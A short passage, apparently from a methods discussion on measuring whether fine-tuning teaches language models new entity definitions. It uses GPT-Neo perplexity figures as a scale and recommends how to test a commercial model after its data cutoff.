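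The same test can provide a scale for the last step. GPT-Neo's perplexity on those entities was 33.36 with no added text and 22.33 with the correct definition in the prompt. If fine-tuning lowered it to 29, the reduction would be $(33.36 - 29)/(33.36 - 22.33)$, or about 40%, of the reduction from the definition. If the definition doesn't help in the prompt either, the test items are probably unrelated to it, and a lack of improvement on them wouldn't show that the update failed.

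Researchers can't search a commercial model's training corpus, so the first two steps depend on the developer's dates. For GPT-6 Astra, a suitable entity would have to become publicly known after 6 August 2026, the latest date in OpenAI's summary, and preferably after the model's release. Researchers should turn off search, leave out the system prompt and record the exact model version. Lai and Huang did not record the exact versions of the models they used through an online service, so they can't rule out that a provider changed something between runs.
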